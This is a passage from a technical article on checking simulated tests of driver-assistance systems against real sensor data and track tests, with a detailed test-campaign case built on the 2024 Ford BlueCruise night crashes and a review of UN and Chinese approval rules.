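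For occupied pixels, the simulated and real results agreed most closely in fog. The network marked most of the image as occupied in both versions, so it classified nearly every occupied pixel correctly. A tester who looked only at the share of occupied pixels classified correctly would have judged the fog simulation the most realistic of the three.

### Object lists and laser scans

In their 2011 paper *Analysis and Validation of Perception Sensor Models*, Roth, Dirndorfer and colleagues compared object lists from a real sensor and a simulated one. They drove a test car into a stationary object, once on a straight path and once on a curve, and measured its position precisely by satellite. They then moved a virtual car along the same paths in Virtual Test Drive, the program Volkswagen used for its consumer-test study, and recorded the output of an idealised sensor.

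The simulated and real distances and speeds matched well when the object was more than about 5 metres away. They differed clearly just before the collision, and on the curve the real sensor reported one object as several. At 30 km/h, a function that triggers full braking 0.6 seconds before a collision acts at 5 metres. At lower speeds, it acts within the range where the simulated data were wrong. The real sensor also occasionally lost the object for a moment, which an idealised model doesn't reproduce. A function that handles such gaps badly could therefore pass in simulation and fail on the road.

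In 2023, Jabłoński compared results from real and simulated laser scans. The test car had a Velodyne VLP-16 scanner on its front bumper and a computer that used the scans to work out which parts of the road were free. To test with simulated data, Jabłoński unplugged the scanner's network cable and connected a second computer in its place. This computer sent scans from the CARLA simulator in the scanner's own data format, so the car's computer ran the same software on both kinds of data.

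In a car park with three cars ahead and two at the sides, the software marked every car as an obstacle in both the real and simulated scans. Jabłoński concludes that there is no difference between the two, which is too strong because he compared pictures of the results by eye, the simulated car park was only similar to the real one, and he gives no error figures. He tested a motorway, a petrol station and four pedestrians crossing a road only in simulation.

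Jabłoński's description of the simulated scanner suggests where simulated and real results might differ. CARLA doesn't model how strongly each material reflects light, so glass returns as clear a signal as painted metal. It also doesn't reproduce an effect seen in a real scan, where a fence disturbed the points behind it. Parked cars at short range are a poor test of these effects. He also notes that his free-space software follows hand-written rules, and that such software is less sensitive to the quality of its input than a neural network.

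A recent study of a neural network found larger problems, most of them surprisingly mundane. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) trained a detector on simulated laser scans of two real places and tested it on real scans from there. The scanners stood at the roadside, not on a car. Four differences decided how well the detector did:

- The simulated places had no walking pedestrians.
- A simulated scan had about 220,000 points, but a real test scan had only 50,000.
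- Simulated objects were smaller than real ones and had fewer points on them, and the boxes around them were tighter.
- At one of the places, the simulated scans were offset from the real scanner's coordinates.

Correcting these four mistakes doesn't require a better model of how light is reflected. Engineers can find them by comparing simple statistics of real and simulated scans. The study used this method to correct the simulated data and did not change the detector. It used the scans for training, but the same mistakes would also distort a test. For example, a simulator that produces four times as many points as a real sensor could make distant objects easier to detect than they are on the road.

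### The same answer for the same reason

A system may give the same output for a real and a simulated image but base it on different features. For example, a lane-keeping function might steer correctly in both, but rely on the painted line in the real image and on the kerb in the simulated one. It would then pass a simulated test with worn paint, although the real car might leave its lane.

*C-DFF* (2026) describes a method that measures how much a system relies on each kind of object or surface in matching pairs of real and simulated images. The method scores how well the two patterns of reliance match and lists which objects and surfaces became more or less important in simulation. The system must stay unchanged throughout, because the aim is to assess the simulator for that system rather than to adapt the system to the simulator.

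*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) applies this approach to three neural networks, which estimate the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. The real images come from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. The simulated ones come from Virtual KITTI 2, which copies some of those drives and matches the camera position in each real image. The method depends on such exact copies, which are rare. If a parked car is a few pixels further left in the simulated image, the score counts this as a difference in what the system relies on.

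### Volvo's simulator against the test track

In *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, Volvo Cars compared an automated car's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour at the AstaZero test track in Sweden, using three scenarios. In one, the car approaches a stationary dummy car at 70 km/h. In another, a slower car moves into its lane. In the third, the car ahead leaves the lane in a bend and reveals a stationary car. The engineers ran each scenario five times on the track and used the runs that had gone as planned.

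A person drove the car up to the start of each run, so no two runs began at the same place or time. The engineers lined them up by distance:

1. For each run, they found the distance to the target at which the car could first respond to it. For the stationary car, this was the point where it came within range of the sensors.
2. They took the shortest of these distances across all runs.
3. In that run, they went back to an earlier moment when the car was already driving steadily under automated control. The distance at that moment became the common reference point.
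4. They found the same point in every other run by adding up the distance travelled from the recorded speed.

The engineers then gave the simulated car the average starting speed of the real runs. For the scenarios with a stationary car, they also set the range of the simulated sensor to match what the real car had achieved on the track. They compared the curves using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two curves rise and fall in exact proportion, and the relative error:

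relative error = √(mean of (real − simulated)²) ÷ √(mean of real²)

The engineers rate a relative error below 10 per cent as excellent and one above 30 per cent as poor. Compared with the average of the real runs, the results were:

| | Stationary car | Car moving into the lane | Car leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target | 0.99, 7.4% | 0.98, 14.2% | 0.97, 14.1% |
| Speed | 0.99, 4.6% | 0.99, 2.1% | 0.99, 6.1% |
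| Acceleration | 0.91, 14.7% | 0.96, 21.3% | 0.88, 28.4% |

The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because the curves of any two cars that slow down behind the same obstacle will be similar. Suppose a real car starts braking 100 metres from a stationary car, slows down evenly and comes to rest with its bumper touching it. If the simulated car does exactly the same 4 metres further back, the correlation of the distances is 1 and the relative error is 8.9 per cent. Both values are excellent, but one car has touched the obstacle and the other hasn't. (Correlation between the results of many paired tests, which can reduce the number of real tests needed, is a different matter.)

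Acceleration is a stricter test because it shows when and how hard the car brakes, and it had the weakest agreement. The errors also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In one run with the car leaving the lane, the simulated distance was off by 44 per cent and the acceleration by 37 per cent. The engineers attribute this to a poor run on the track. But if a real car's behaviour varies that much between runs, a single simulated curve can't represent it, and it would be more useful to know whether the simulation covers the same range.

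The study can't show whether the car would detect the target at the right moment, because the simulated sensors are idealised and the engineers adjusted their range using the same track runs they later compared with the simulation. That is reasonable for testing decisions and control, which Volvo uses the simulator for. To show that the simulator can predict a new situation, the engineers would have to compare it with track runs they hadn't used for tuning. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, regulates such comparisons.

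### Searching recordings for a simulated failure

When a simulated test fails, engineers can rebuild the scene on a track to see whether the failure is real, but this takes a lot of work. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, suggest looking for the same situation in a manufacturer's existing recordings. Engineers describe the failure in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios, and a search program finds matching recordings. They then replay these recordings to the system under test. The original method searched single images, and Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, extended it to movements over time. Both papers deal with automated driving, but the method suits driver assistance equally well.

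An emergency brake might intervene needlessly in simulation whenever the driver is about to steer round a parked car. The 2025 paper describes an example that fits this case, with two cars in the same lane, one of them stationary. The ego vehicle follows the lane and changes lanes when its distance to the stationary car falls below a limit, which can be anything from 1 to 15 metres.

The program searches the labels of a recording, which list the position and behaviour of each road user, and never looks at the images. In the example, the recording has two cars and five moments. The program first tries car 1 as the ego vehicle and rejects it, because car 1 never moves. It then tries car 2:

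| Moment | Distance | Behaviour the description allows | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | Follow lane | Follow lane |
| 2 | 14 m | Follow or change lane | Follow lane |
| 3 | 10 m | Follow or change lane | Change lane |
| 4 | 6.0 m | Follow or change lane | Change lane |
| 5 | 1.4 m | Follow or change lane | Follow lane |

At 20 metres, car 2 is beyond every possible limit, so it must stay in its lane. From 14 metres on, it may stay or change lanes, because the limit could be higher or lower than the distance. The recorded behaviour is allowed at all five moments, so the recording matches. If car 2 had changed lanes at 20 metres, the program would have rejected the recording.

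Engineers can now replay the camera and radar data from that drive. If the function brakes again, the failure also occurs with real sensor data. Open-loop replay is enough for this check.

In 2021, Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 images from nuScenes. Three people looked for the same five situations by hand, and only images that all three had chosen counted as human matches:

| Situation | People | Program |
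|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Ego vehicle driving against traffic, another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The program found every image that the people had found. Of the 16 extra images of pedestrians, eight were correct matches that the people had overlooked. The other eight were wrong because the labels placed a pedestrian in the intersection when he was on the pavement beside it, so the search can only be as accurate as the labels. It also becomes slow in busy scenes, because the program may have to try many ways of matching road users in the description to those in the recording. With four in the description and ten in the recording, there are 5,040 possible matches. Kim and his co-authors had left out images with more than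 four objects, mainly to make the task easier for the people.

The 2025 version was more accurate and much faster than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two general AI models that answered questions about the videos. However, each of the four test situations had only five videos, and both AI models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. A formal search has the advantage that engineers can check why a recording matched, because the result follows exactly from the description and the labels.

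It is harder to prove that a simulated failure is a false alarm than to confirm that it is real. One recording in which the function brakes needlessly confirms the failure, but by the 3/N rule, engineers need about 30 matching drives without a failure to put its rate below 10 per cent. Those drives must also share whatever caused the failure. If low sun was the cause and the labels don't record the sun's position, most of the matching drives may have taken place without low sun.

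Sometimes the search finds nothing, as with the car cutting in. The question then remains open, but engineers know which situation to record next. The search is most likely to find nothing for the most dangerous scenarios.

The method also checks only failures found in simulation, so it can't reveal cases where the system passes in the simulator but fails in reality. To find those, engineers have to recreate failures from the road or track in the simulator and see whether the system fails there too.

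### What 235 studies measure

Lambertenghi and his co-authors examined how often researchers connect these kinds of agreement. They searched one large database in May 2026, found 4,195 publications and selected 235 peer-reviewed studies on driver assistance and automated driving. In 179 of these, researchers try to reduce the reality gap, and in the other 56 they only measure it. Of all 235 studies, 132 compare simulation and reality directly or in matched runs, and 130 compare how well a system performs its task.

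The studies use four main families of measures:

| What the studies measure | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour and paths | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

The perception family covers both image similarity and detection similarity. Only 61 studies use at least two of the four families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Only eight report how often a system passed or had to hand over control, and six test emergency braking.

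Lambertenghi and colleagues warn against reading too much into these numbers. A study that measures both images and collisions hasn't necessarily shown that a fault in the images caused the collisions, and how many studies did so can't be determined from their data. The numbers are counts of publications, so they don't measure how well the methods work, and they leave out unpublished work in industry, where much driver-assistance testing takes place.

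In proposed experiments to show how simulator differences affect test results, researchers would change the simulator in a controlled way, for instance by adding a small sensor delay, and trace the effect through the car's behaviour to the verdict. They would then report how often each change turns a pass into a fail.

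## A combined campaign for one hazard: a stopped car at night

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stationary cars on US motorways at night, and three people died. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed on certain mapped motorways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked.

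This hazard is hard to cover with any single test method. Few recorded drives contain a stopped car in a motorway lane, a simulator has to imitate how an unlit car looks to a camera, and a track test at motorway speed can wreck the test car.

### What the investigators found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the first Ford was travelling at 120 km/h in San Antonio when it hit a Honda in the middle lane. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. The driver was mostly looking at the centre screen for directions to a charging station.

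The second crash happened eight days later in Philadelphia, in roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h. The Ford was doing 117 km/h. It hit a Hyundai whose driver had apparently stopped to help a broken-down Toyota. The Ford's driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. The car's own data show what the combined camera and radar system reported about the lane ahead:

| Time before impact | Reported object |
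|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | Moving vehicle, 71 m away |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None |
| 0.4 s | Stationary vehicle, 15 m away |
| 0.2 s | Stationary vehicle, 8 m away |

The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved round the Hyundai. The system rates its confidence in a detection from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. The rating stayed at 0 until the impact.

The NTSB attributes both crashes mainly to the drivers, who relied too much on the system. As contributing factors, it lists the car's failure to detect and respond to the Honda in San Antonio and the excessive speed that BlueCruise allowed in Philadelphia.

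Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 105 km/h, it doesn't slow down for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have previously detected it moving. Ford told the investigators that it wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs, bridges and other harmless objects. Emergency braking had no such speed limit, but Ford said it didn't expect current camera and radar systems to reach the confidence needed to brake in these conditions.

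Ratings at the time couldn't have revealed the problem. The US programmes tested emergency braking for a stationary car only at speeds up to 40 km/h, and Euro NCAP only up to 80 km/h. The Mach-E did well in both.

NHTSA opened its own inquiry in April 2024 and extended it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis of about 129,000 Mach-Es. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the cruise control's limit as 100 km/h rather than 105. The agency had reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash, including some about other Ford models. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Many customers also reported that the cruise control unexpectedly failed to slow down for such vehicles. Federal investigations were ongoing when the NTSB announced its findings in March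 2026, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight*. The Philadelphia driver was still awaiting trial on a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, according to Newsday.

### How early the car has to be sure

A test campaign needs a target, and for this hazard the most useful one is the distance at which the system must first detect the stopped car:

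required distance = speed × (confirmation time + brake delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the system needs 0.5 seconds to confirm an object, the brakes respond after another 0.2 seconds, and the car then decelerates at 9 m/s². To avoid a collision, the system must detect the stopped car from 36 metres away when travelling at 72 km/h, 62 metres at 100 km/h and 85 metres at 120 km/h. For the cruise control to stop the car more gently from 120 km/h, at 3 m/s², it must detect the obstacle from about 210 metres away. Sensors distinguish cars from bridges and signs less reliably at such distances, which explains Ford's restriction.

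In Philadelphia, the system first reported the Hyundai at 15 metres. Full braking at that moment, with the same brake delay, would have cut the impact speed from 115 to about 106 km/h. A better braking rule alone would therefore have achieved little.

The NTSB concludes that at the speed limit of 72 km/h, the Ford would have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or reduce the impact. It bases this on existing tests in which the same model detected its target in time. If the system had again reported the Hyundai at only 15 metres, the Ford would still have hit it at about 50 km/h. Engineers therefore need to find out why the system detected the Hyundai so late. Possible reasons are the Hyundai's position, its lights, the darkness and the car that swerved away.

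### Which test for which question

The following campaign and its numbers are illustrative. The guiding rule is to run each test in the cheapest environment where the part that decides the result is real. This rule is easier to apply if testers state separately which parts of a test are real, as Lambertenghi and colleagues propose. Perception matters most for this hazard, so the campaign starts with real sensor data. Simulation then covers variations nobody has recorded, and track tests check whether the simulated failures are real.

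SimFusion automates a similar choice with a classifier that assigns each run to a simple or a detailed simulator. Engineers could train such a classifier to choose between simulation and track testing, but they would need many scenarios already run in both.

| Step | What engineers learn | Risk avoided | Result that sends the work back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search recordings | How drivers encounter stopped cars at night | Staging the hazard in traffic | Too few cases of one kind, such as unlit cars: record more |
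| Replay them | Detection distance and false activations with real sensor data | Untested software braking on public roads | Late detection or false braking: change the perception software |
| Simulate variations | Which speeds, lights and positions cause failures | Hundreds of real collisions | Disagreement with replay: correct the sensor model. Failures at required speeds: change the function |
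| Test on a track | Whether the failures are real, and how the brakes perform | Hitting a real car | Failure on the track: change the function. Failure only in simulation: correct the simulator |
| Monitor the fleet | Which situations the engineers missed | Repeating an unnoticed failure | A new kind of event: add it to the recordings and start again |

### Finding stopped cars in recordings

Searching a fleet's recordings only for stationary vehicles that the system detected would miss the ones it overlooked. To find those, engineers could look for moments at night when drivers braked hard or changed lanes suddenly. They could also start from the moment a car passes a stopped vehicle, when the sensors record it clearly, and trace it back through the recording to where it first came into view.

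Both crashes show how useful such a search could be. In San Antonio, a Chevrolet changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda seconds before the Ford arrived, and in Philadelphia, a Hyundai Genesis swerved round the two stopped cars. With suitable sensors, the Chevrolet and the Hyundai would each have recorded the hazard.

For automated driving, Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation*, use accident databases and police records to choose recording sites. At these sites they look for near misses rather than waiting for an accident, and they define a near miss as a situation where mainly luck, not skill, prevented an accident. This definition is too narrow for measuring detection distance, because a driver who sees the stopped car early and brakes calmly provides equally good sensor data. The definition is more useful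 for estimating how often the hazard would end in a crash.

For this hazard, engineers need recordings from cars. Eisemann and colleagues record traffic from vehicles, roadside posts and a light aircraft, but the aircraft's camera doesn't work in the dark. A roadside thermal camera can run for weeks but doesn't show whether a vehicle's lights are on.

Accident data can fill some of the gaps. *A Needle in a Haystack* suggests that ordinary driving data may be better for covering a wide range of situations, and accident data for finding the rare ones that make a system fail. Both Fords hit vehicles that had probably stopped before coming into view. The search should therefore separate these cases from those at the end of a traffic jam, where the sensors may have detected the last car while it was still moving and the cruise control responds differently.

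### Replaying the approach

Suppose the search finds 400 approaches to a stopped car. Engineers replay the camera and radar data to the new software in open loop and note the distance at which it confirms the obstacle.

If a recorded driver changed lanes 120 metres before the stopped car, the recording contains no images of the last 120 metres from the original lane. If the software hasn't confirmed the obstacle by then, engineers know only that it would have done so at less than 120 metres, if at all. They need to keep such cases in the analysis as upper limits on the detection distance, because leaving them out removes late detections and makes the average distance look too good.

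Engineers also have to replay ordinary night drives past bridges, signs and parked vehicles, because letting the cruise control respond to stationary objects at 120 km/h might solve the original problem but cause false braking. They need to check the false-braking rate with the 3/N rule. The new version should go forward only if it meets the targets for both stopped cars and false braking, since either target is easy to meet alone.

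### Varying the scene

Engineers first rebuild some of the recorded approaches in the simulator and compare the detection distances with those from replay. If the software confirms an unlit car at 60 metres in replay but at 110 metres in simulation, simulated tests of unlit cars will be too easy. The cause could be how the simulator models the headlights, the car's paint and reflectors, or the camera's noise. The engineers should correct this before they run any variations.

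Testers can vary the ego vehicle's speed from 70 to 130 km/h, the street lighting, the stopped car's lights and its position in the lane. The Philadelphia crash suggests two more variations. The Hyundai stood towards the left edge of its lane, apparently with a person beside it, and another car may have hidden it until shortly before the crash. The NTSB couldn't determine how long the Ford's view was blocked, so a simulation should cover a range of times.

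In some combinations, the ego vehicle cannot stop in time. Suppose it is travelling at 120 km/h and the car ahead leaves the lane when the stopped car is two seconds, or 67 metres, away. With the same delays and braking as before, the ego vehicle will hit the stopped car at about 65 km/h. The function shouldn't fail the test for that collision, but it should reduce the impact speed to roughly this value. The NTSB estimates that cutting the impact speed from 119 to 63 km/h lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

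For the next step, engineers need both the failures that a search algorithm finds and a separate random sample of scenarios.

### Confirming failures with a soft target

On the track, a driving robot steers the car towards a soft dummy vehicle in the dark. Even a soft target can damage a car at 120 km/h, so the robot should steer away at a set distance if the function hasn't braked. Engineers can still measure when the car detected the target, but not how the last part of the braking would have gone, which they can test at lower speeds.

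They should also repeat on the track some scenarios that the car passed in simulation. Otherwise they would find only false alarms and miss cases where the car passes in simulation but fails on the track. They should check the dummy too. If it reflects radar or headlights more strongly than an old car with its lights off, the track test will be too easy, even though everything in it is physically real.

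### News from the road

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when the NTSB asked about it. Many of its cars regularly sent driving data to the company, but the data didn't include whether the airbags had deployed.

US manufacturers must report certain crashes that happen while such a system is in use, or within 30 seconds of its use. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 of these crashes and Tesla reported 2,439. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its cases from data sent by the car, while Ford learned of at most two that way. The counts therefore can't be used to judge whose system is safer, and the NTSB concludes that many crashes probably go unreported. It recommends that new cars with such systems automatically notify the manufacturer of crashes.

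Testing requires more than a notification. The module that recorded the Philadelphia crash stored only the last two seconds before impact, with one small image per second. At 71 mph (114 km/h), the car was about 64 metres from the Hyundai when that recording began, almost exactly where full braking had to begin. The data don't show what the sensors detected earlier, when the system should have been confirming the obstacle. To replay such an event to new software, engineers would need the full camera and radar data from at least the last ten seconds before impact.

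Cars can also report events that don't end in a crash, for example when a driver brakes hard for a stationary vehicle that the function has ignored. The customer complaints in NHTSA's files describe such events but don't include the sensor data. Engineers can use new events to improve the software, but they then need other recordings to test it.

### One estimate from real and simulated runs

Control variates are a statistical method for combining the uncertain average from a few track runs with the precise but possibly wrong average from thousands of simulated runs. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to automated driving and robots.

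Engineers run each real test again in simulation, under the same conditions, to obtain pairs of results. They also run many more simulations without a real counterpart. The estimate is:

estimate = real average + β × (average of the additional simulations − average of the paired simulations)

The part in brackets shows whether the real tests happened to include unusually easy or difficult conditions. The factor β determines how strongly to correct for this. Its best value depends on the correlation ρ between the paired results and on how widely each kind of result varies:

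β = k/(k + n) × ρ × (standard deviation of real results ÷ standard deviation of simulated results)

Here n is the number of pairs and k the number of additional simulations. With this value, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²) × variance using the real tests alone

Suppose engineers choose 20 combinations of speed, lighting and position at random and measure the detection distance for each on the track. The average is 82 metres, with a standard deviation of 15. In simulation, the same 20 combinations average 90 metres, with a standard deviation of 13.5. The correlation between the track and simulated distances is 0.9. Another 10,000 simulated runs, drawn at random from the same range of conditions, average 94 metres.

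The factor β is almost exactly 1. The 20 paired simulations average 4 metres less than the 10,000 others, so the track tests probably had slightly harder conditions than usual. The estimate is therefore 82 + 4 = 86 metres. The simulator's distances are 8 metres too long on average, but this error occurs in both simulated averages and cancels out of the estimate.

With so many simulations, k/(k + n) is almost 1, and the variance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of its original value. The standard error falls from 3.4 to 1.5 metres. The engineers would need about 105 track tests, instead of 20, to achieve this without simulations. With only 20 simulations instead of 10,000, the variance would fall to about 60 per cent.

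With 20 pairs and a measured correlation of 0.9, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.76 and 0.96, so the remaining variance could be anything from 8 to 42 per cent.

The method also requires the real and simulated tests to come from the same range of conditions. Track runs that engineers chose because the function had failed in simulation don't meet this requirement and would make the function look worse than it is. The campaign therefore needs some randomly chosen track runs for the estimate and separate ones to confirm failures. Luo and colleagues suggest that corrections like those in importance sampling might allow the use of deliberately selected tests, but leave this to future work.

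### Strong and weak correlations

The largest gains in *Sim2Val* come from real drives reconstructed in a simulator. For 138 events at intersections, Luo and colleagues compared how close the car came to another vehicle in reality and in simulation. Adding 781 more simulations reduced the variance of their estimate by 82.9 per cent. Without those additional simulations, they would have needed 807 real events for the same precision.

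The correlation in this test was 0.995, which a campaign for stopped cars is unlikely to match. Each simulation started from the recording of the same real event and used the same driving software, so much of the distance to other vehicles was already determined. Predicting when a camera will recognise an unlit car is harder.

Simulation helped much less in a test with a four-legged robot. The researchers measured how accurately it followed speed commands in 200 real runs, with 400 additional simulations. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3 per cent. They then used some of the pairs of simulated and real results to train a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 in one version, but the pairs used for training were no longer available for the estimate,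 and the variance was still only about 6 per cent lower than with real tests alone.

Luo and colleagues also used the method to estimate the results of closed-loop simulations from open-loop ones, which need less computing. At intersections, with 565 pairs and 1,320 additional open-loop runs, the variance fell by at most 22 per cent, or 35 per cent with a trained model. For the share of runs in which the time to collision dropped below one second, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results was only about 0.43. Open-loop runs probably predict such close calls poorly because they leave out how the car and the traffic react to each other.

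### Too few real failures

Average detection distance is a convenient measure because every run provides a useful value. But the average could be 86 metres even if the car doesn't detect the obstacle at all in one of every 200 approaches, and those approaches cause the crashes.

Engineers learn very little from most real runs if they try to estimate the rate of missed activations directly. If the true rate is 1 in 200, there is a 90 per cent chance that 20 track runs will include no missed activations. The real results are then all the same, so engineers cannot calculate a correlation, and the method estimates a rate of zero with zero uncertainty.

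Even 200 pairs would contain only one real failure on average. If the simulator also fails once, the measured correlation is 1 when both failures occur in the same pair and about zero otherwise. A single pair therefore determines whether the simulations seem to remove all the uncertainty or none of it.

A high rate of agreement doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example with 1,000 scenarios, simulation and track gave the same verdict in 97 per cent of cases, but the correlation between the verdicts was only 0.66. Even with unlimited simulations, the variance would fall only to 57 per cent of its original value. Luo and colleagues limit their method to averages and leave extreme risks to further research.

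Real crashes could provide some of the missing evidence, but few are suitable. Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, tested a model that generates rear-end crashes from four causes: the driver looking away, following too closely, braking too weakly or not reacting at all. They compared its results with crashes from GIDAS, the German crash investigation. They selected 103 crashes from 15 years of data, excluding all those that happened in the dark.

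The GIDAS data also include only crashes with an injury, whereas an estimated 70 to 75 per cent of rear-end crashes cause only property damage. A simulator that correctly generates many minor crashes would therefore seem to disagree with the data. Bärgman and colleagues corrected for this by removing minor crashes from the simulated results to match the database's selection. Even then, the simulated crashes were somewhat milder than the real ones. For a stopped car at night, engineers would have to make a similar comparison with even fewer cases.

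### What carmakers disclose, and the driver's part

Li Auto's published totals for its emergency brake, described earlier, show the scale of its tests but not how many of the kilometres included a stopped car on a dark motorway.

General Motors has put hundreds of volunteers in real cars inside a 360-degree simulator in Michigan, according to the Associated Press' *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (2026). GM records their eye movements, sweating and signs of stress while the simulator shows them traffic, rain and roadworks. The company wants to let drivers take their eyes off the road from 2028, starting with one Cadillac model.

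The campaign for stopped cars needs such tests too, because both Fords relied on drivers who weren't paying attention. Ford's system warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The San Antonio driver received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, then kept looking back and forth between the road and the screen. The system rated him as attentive until the impact.

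The NTSB recommends that Ford's system also count short glances away from the road that add up over time. Engineers could run such a system on recorded eye movements to see when it would have warned the driver. But the recorded driver can't react to the new warning, so engineers would need to test people in a simulator to find out whether the warning makes drivers look up in time.

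## What approval rules and rating schemes ask of simulated and real tests

In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, as BlueCruise does, the rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Approval requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, physical tests, and monitoring of the cars after sale. Simulation is optional:

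| Test | What it is for | Who decides the details |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Situations that could endanger people, such as a stationary car ahead | The authority, based on what the manufacturer says the system can do |
| Public road | Normal traffic, including difficult situations near the system's limits | The authority, which picks the route, time of day and conditions |
| Virtual | Variations of the physical tests, and situations that didn't occur on the road drive | The manufacturer, with the authority's agreement |

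### Testing what the manufacturer has declared

In the test with a stationary car, the test vehicle drives straight towards it, at most half a metre off centre. The manufacturer declares the highest speed at which the system can cope, and the authority checks that claim. The regulation itself doesn't prescribe a speed. A limit like the 105 km/h in Ford's cruise control would presumably appear in the declaration, and the test would stay below it.

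The authority runs each basic test twice. If one run fails, it repeats the test once, and two successful runs are enough to pass. A system that succeeds in a share p of all runs therefore passes with a probability of:

p² + 2p²(1 − p)

This comes to 90 per cent for a system that fails one run in five. The tests can reveal that a system can't do what its manufacturer claims, but they are weak evidence of how reliably a capable system does it.

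Another test resembles the Philadelphia crash. The car under test travels at 70 km/h behind a car travelling at 50 km/h, which changes lanes three seconds before it would hit a stationary car. The authority must then vary the test, for instance with a later lane change or a different kind of stationary vehicle. The minimum list of variations doesn't include darkness for either test, though the authority can add it. The road drive must cover different times of day but excludes safety-critical situations. Much of the evidence on how the system handles a stopped car at night may therefore come from the manufacturer's own files.

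The same is true of false activations. The regulation sets no minimum distance for the road drive. By the 3/N rule, even 1,000 km without unnecessary braking would show only that the rate is below 300 per 100,000 km.

After approval, the UN rule requires manufacturers to report crashes in which someone needed medical help or an airbag deployed, if the system was on within the five seconds before the crash. The US rule in the previous section uses 30 seconds. The UN requirement covers only crashes the manufacturer becomes aware of, so it has the same gap that left Ford uninformed for weeks.

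### What makes a simulation count

A manufacturer that submits simulated results under Regulation No. 171 must also submit a credibility assessment. An annex lists five properties to examine: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the purpose.

The assessment is compulsory, but almost all of the annex's provisions on its content are recommendations. The annex also gives no figure for how closely simulated and real results must agree. The manufacturer chooses and justifies the measures and the tolerance. This flexibility is understandable in a regulation that covers everything from lane keeping to roundabouts, but two manufacturers could apply very different standards.

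The UN has been revising the regulation since it came into force. One set of amendments became binding in September 2025, according to a United Nations notification (2025). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists further proposals from May 2026, including changes to the annex's passages on simulation data and on how much harm a wrong result could do.

### China's standard for combined driver assistance

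China will have its own compulsory standard, GB 47955-2026, from 1 January 2027. Li's (2026) *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced it on 2 July 2026. It covers combined driver assistance, which is available in 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. Over 30 per cent of models can also follow a navigation route.

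The April 2026 draft covered passenger and goods vehicles and distinguished between single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-guided assistance (Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released*, 2026). The final standard also sets compulsory requirements for functional safety and cybersecurity, and the German company Validas considers it stricter than the rules in many other regions (Validas' *China makes ISO 26262 mandatory for L2 vehicles*). Validas advises manufacturers on such requirements, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

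Simulation companies are already selling products for the standard. 51WORLD's *智驾L2/L3强标实施倒计时！SimOne构建高可信准入验证体系* (2026) announces a simulator with 136 ready-made scenarios for driver assistance and 890 for China's separate standard on automated driving. The company gives 27 June as the publication date of the driver-assistance standard and says its scenarios cover every function and condition to be tested.

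51WORLD also offers two credibility checks. For the camera, engineers compare the positions of a chequerboard's corners in real and simulated images. For the vehicle, they compare the simulated vehicle's speed, turning rate and acceleration with measurements from a real car. The chequerboard check tests whether the virtual camera puts objects in the right place in the image, but not whether the image has the noise, glare and darkness of a real one, which would matter more for an unlit car at night.

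### Euro NCAP's spot checks

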